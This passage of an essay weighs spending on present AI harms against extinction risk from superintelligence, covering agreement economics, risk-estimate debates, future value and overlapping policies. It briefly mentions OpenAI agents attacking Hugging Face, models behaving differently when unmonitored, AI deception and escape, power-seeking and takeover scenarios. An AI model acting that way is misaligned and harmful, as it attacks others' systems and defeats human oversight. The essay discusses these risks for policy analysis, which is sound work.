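A $1 million campaign is therefore a bargain in the first row and a poor choice in the others, and nobody has good evidence about which row a real campaign belongs in. We should also subtract the chance of doing harm from the chance of success. A campaign that was as likely to wreck a good agreement as to succeed, for instance by convincing one government that its rival was racing, would have an expected benefit of zero.

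### Why agreements strain the method

Ranking options works best when each extra dollar does a little more good. For example, twice as many bed nets save roughly twice as many lives, at least until most people have one. But if an agreement works only once enough actors join, persuading one more matters only when the agreement is exactly one actor short.

Suppose that nine of ten developers each decide independently whether to join. The table shows the chance that persuading the tenth changes the outcome.

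| Chance that each of the others joins | If seven must join | If all ten must join |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 0.00005% |
| 50% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 4% | 39% |

If everyone has to join, the same work is over 700,000 times more valuable when the others are likely to join than when they aren't. Neglectedness can therefore be misleading, because although a crowded field is usually a reason to work on something else, a campaign for a unanimous agreement may be hopeless while few people support it and become worthwhile as more do.

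Donors can also easily count the same benefit several times. Suppose an agreement needs all ten developers to join, and ten campaigns each persuade one. The agreement would have failed if any one campaign had, so each can be credited with the whole benefit. If the agreement does as much good as $40 million of bed nets and each campaign costs $30 million, each looks worthwhile alone, but together they cost $300 million. Donors should therefore judge such campaigns as a group.

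Finally, people learn very little from failure. If the one in 10,000 estimate is right, most such efforts change nothing and a rare success saves 80 million expected lives. A donor who sees a hundred failures can't tell whether the estimate was right or far too high. Real agreements are usually less all-or-nothing, since even a failed negotiation may produce better inspection tools or useful contacts between governments.

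### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor think these calculations start from numbers that nobody has. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by using a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Human extinction by AI has no precedent, and no such theory covers it, so forecasters have only personal judgment.

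Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) gave 0.38%. If the superforecasters were right, no agreement could cut the risk by a whole percentage point, because the total risk is smaller than that. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

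The argument that AI systems would seek power is the closest thing to a theory. Carlsmith's version has six steps, from the claim that sufficiently powerful AI will be feasible by 2070 to the claim that losing power to it would be a catastrophe. Giving each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, results in a total risk of 26%, while giving each 50% results in less than 2%.

Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the usual defences of the instrumental convergence argument show that power would help an AI with many goals, but not that the AI would take as much power as it could. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care so little about everything else that it was willing to permanently disempower humanity in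 pursuit of its goals. He also notes that language models understand such conflicts. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

But an agent can understand that an action is wrong and still take it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could probably have explained why they shouldn't. Their attack was far from an attempt to control humanity, so Thorstad is right to ask for a better argument. Still, the attack suggests that polite refusals in conversation are weak evidence of what agents will do.

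The uncertainty also doesn't favour inaction. A government that leaves AI development alone is relying on a judgment that the risk is small enough. Without a firm estimate of a project's effect, donors can still work out the smallest effect that would justify its cost. A $1 million effort is as cost-effective as bed nets if it cuts the chance of extinction by one in 40 million. But almost anyone could claim an effect that small for their project, so donors should still ask for evidence that it would reduce the risk.

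### How much is the future worth?

The figure of 8,000 lives excludes everyone not yet born. Bostrom has argued that if a billion people could live on Earth at any given time for another billion years, the future would contain 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk by one in a million would then save 10 billion expected lives, more than any effort to help people alive today could save.

Thorstad rejects this conclusion in *High risk, low reward* (2023), even though he accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully. Suppose a century of human life has value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the world is

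v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth. Surviving the present century is worth v/r, which includes the value of this century and the expected value of all later ones. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of surviving it rises by f·r, so the gain is

f·r × v/r = f·v

If pessimists are right that the risk is high, there is more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save. These effects cancel out, so even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

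In the earlier example, a cut of one in a million with r at 20% would save about 4 million years of life if the population stayed at 8 billion. People alive today have roughly 40 years left on average, so counting only them gives 320,000 years. Including future generations makes the effort about 12 times as valuable, whereas using Bostrom's figure multiplies the number of lives by over a million.

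The result changes if humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk falls permanently. Here is Thorstad's estimate, in centuries of human life, of the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
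| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, because the technologies that make the present dangerous will keep advancing. But even a 10% chance of the case worth 160 centuries adds 16 centuries to the expected value. He also leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every risk, which is a large omission when the concern is superintelligence. Still, anyone who hopes to keep power divided among many actors can't rely on such an entity to make the future safe.

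Preventing one catastrophe also leaves the risk of others. Thorstad revised a 2017 estimate of the value of biosecurity spending, which had assumed that humanity would otherwise survive a million years. Adding a total extinction risk of 20% per century raised one version of the estimated cost per year of life saved from $18–50 to $7,100–20,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Similarly, a world that avoided superintelligence could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

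### Duties to people harmed now

Counting expected lives leaves out who caused a harm and who should repair it. If a company's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the company owes that person a remedy, even if the money could save lives elsewhere. Many present harms are also hard to compare with deaths. For example, nobody has a convincing way to weigh a thousand unfair rejections against a life.

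This objection is a good reason not to use the ranking for every decision. But duties to repair a harm fall mainly on those who caused it and on the governments responsible for protecting the victims. A donor who had no part in the harm is freer to choose. Extinction would also kill the people AI harms today, so a duty to protect living people is a reason to prevent it too.

### Some chances close early

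*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that some opportunities will disappear before superintelligence arrives. The paper is responding to people who would solve alignment first and leave everything else to a helpful superintelligence, but its argument also affects what to do first today.

Early rules tend to last. The main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. New institutions and treaties also take years to create. Rivals may be willing to share power only while neither knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them had built superintelligence, it would have little reason to share.

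Remedies for present harms would more often still work if delayed by a year, although people would suffer in the meantime and some losses are permanent. But early decisions about present harms can also be hard to reverse. For example, once thousands of employers depend on the same hiring software, replacing it becomes expensive. For either kind of problem, therefore, a closing opportunity is a reason to act soon only if the action has a fair chance of working.

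### Could small harms add up to a catastrophe?

The choice is less stark for a society than for one person, who can spend an hour on only one problem. A society can divide the work among people with different skills, and a lawyer who specialises in discrimination would be little use at designing chip monitors. The ranking also applies only to the next dollar spent. As one problem receives more money, the easiest work on it gets done, and another problem may become the better use of money.

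The conflict may be even smaller if present harms could themselves lead to a catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat today's AI as worsening other dangers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

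Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has made people distrust the news and each other, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into war.

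*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explains more generally how one harm can worsen another. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust hospitals and officials, as Covid did in Britain. Wealthy people who can protect themselves may see little need to act, and false information makes it harder to agree on what to do. Bales assumes a multipolar world at first, but thinks such a polycrisis could end with a few people holding extreme power, with humanity gradually losing control to competing AI systems, or with a takeover that a healthier society would have stopped.

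Interactions between crises can make it much more likely that a country faces more than it can handle. Suppose a country can handle three major crises at once but not four, and six kinds of crisis each have a 20% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of four or more is 1.7%. If weakened institutions double the chance of each to 40%, the chance of four or more rises to 18%.

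This could plausibly get a society into serious trouble, but it is much less clear that the trouble would be permanent. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, which explains why a crisis could spread but not why nobody could rebuild. Crises can also prompt repairs. Bales acknowledges that dramatic accidents might lead to better regulation, and he argues only that the scenario deserves study. Nobody can estimate its probability any better than that of a sudden takeover, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to both.

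The argument also doesn't imply that every present harm is a step towards catastrophe. Biased hiring software is worth fixing because it is unfair, whether or not it weakens society's ability to handle a crisis.

### Which measures serve both aims?

Several measures would help with both kinds of danger. Others help with one and may make the other worse.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on the risk from superintelligence |
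|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals discrimination, fraud and common attacks | Reveals deception and escapes while systems are still weak |
| Outside audits | Can find bias or poor protection of users | Can find dangerous abilities and broken safety commitments |
| Better security | Protects hospitals and personal data | Makes model weights harder to steal and computers harder to take over |
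| Open-weight release | Lets outsiders study models and makes users less dependent on a few companies, but also helps criminals | Prevents anyone from recalling a dangerous model |
| Moratorium | Leaves existing models in use and delays improvements to them | Could stop anyone from building superintelligence |

The first three serve both aims only if people design them to. An auditor who can see only a hiring tool's decisions can test it for bias, but can't check whether the underlying model behaves differently when it isn't being monitored. Kasirzadeh suggests that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine this with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

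Narrower rules could reduce the conflicts. Governments could allow open release of weaker models while restricting those with dangerous abilities. A moratorium could exempt work that makes existing models fairer or more secure, though officials would have to stop developers from using the exemption to build more capable models. Some conflict would remain, because researchers in poorer countries may want an open model that others consider too dangerous to release.

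### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that people who disagree about which dangers matter most should support the same policies for different reasons. The paper borrows this idea, called an "incompletely theorized agreement", from constitutional law. Such an agreement suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Countries with very different beliefs adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

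They suggest four areas for AI: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, international rules on military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on systems that manipulate or secretly monitor people. One supporter of publication norms might worry about fraud and another about the open release of very advanced AI.

Stix and Maas think a united group has more influence over governments. They cite the scientists who worked together against anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. A few chosen cases can't prove the point, but in 2025, groups with very different worries about AI also helped defeat a plan to stop American states from regulating it. Blocking a plan is easier than agreeing on a new one, though.

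Stix and Maas admit that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, and that acting quickly may cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. They also warn against agreeing only on vague principles. A certification scheme that lists the required tests is a real agreement, while a promise to develop AI responsibly may hide the same dispute as before. The parties' reasons for agreeing also matter again when resources are limited, because an audit office with one month to examine a model has to decide how much of that time to devote to bias and how much to signs that the model could escape control.

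### Are present harms easier to solve?

Some present harms are easier to reduce because people can measure them and make partial progress. Many patients are safer if half of all hospitals fix their known weaknesses, whereas a moratorium that only half of the frontier developers join may achieve very little. A regulator can also test a remedy for biased software on real applications, but nobody can run a trial of preventing superintelligence.

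Ordinary good security could probably stop most AI-driven attacks, but many thousands of organisations would have to adopt it, far more than would have to agree to a halt.

For other present harms, people disagree about what a solution would be. In 2016, computer scientists proved that when two groups differ in how often an outcome occurs, an imperfect risk score generally can't have both equal calibration and equal error rates across the groups. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. Inequality is harder still, because reducing it usually requires powerful people to give something up.

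How difficult a task is depends more on the specific task than on whether it addresses present harms or superintelligence. Auditing one widely used hiring tool is much easier than negotiating a moratorium. But setting up a channel for AI incidents between Washington and Beijing, which the two governments have already agreed to do, is probably easier than ending unfair hiring.
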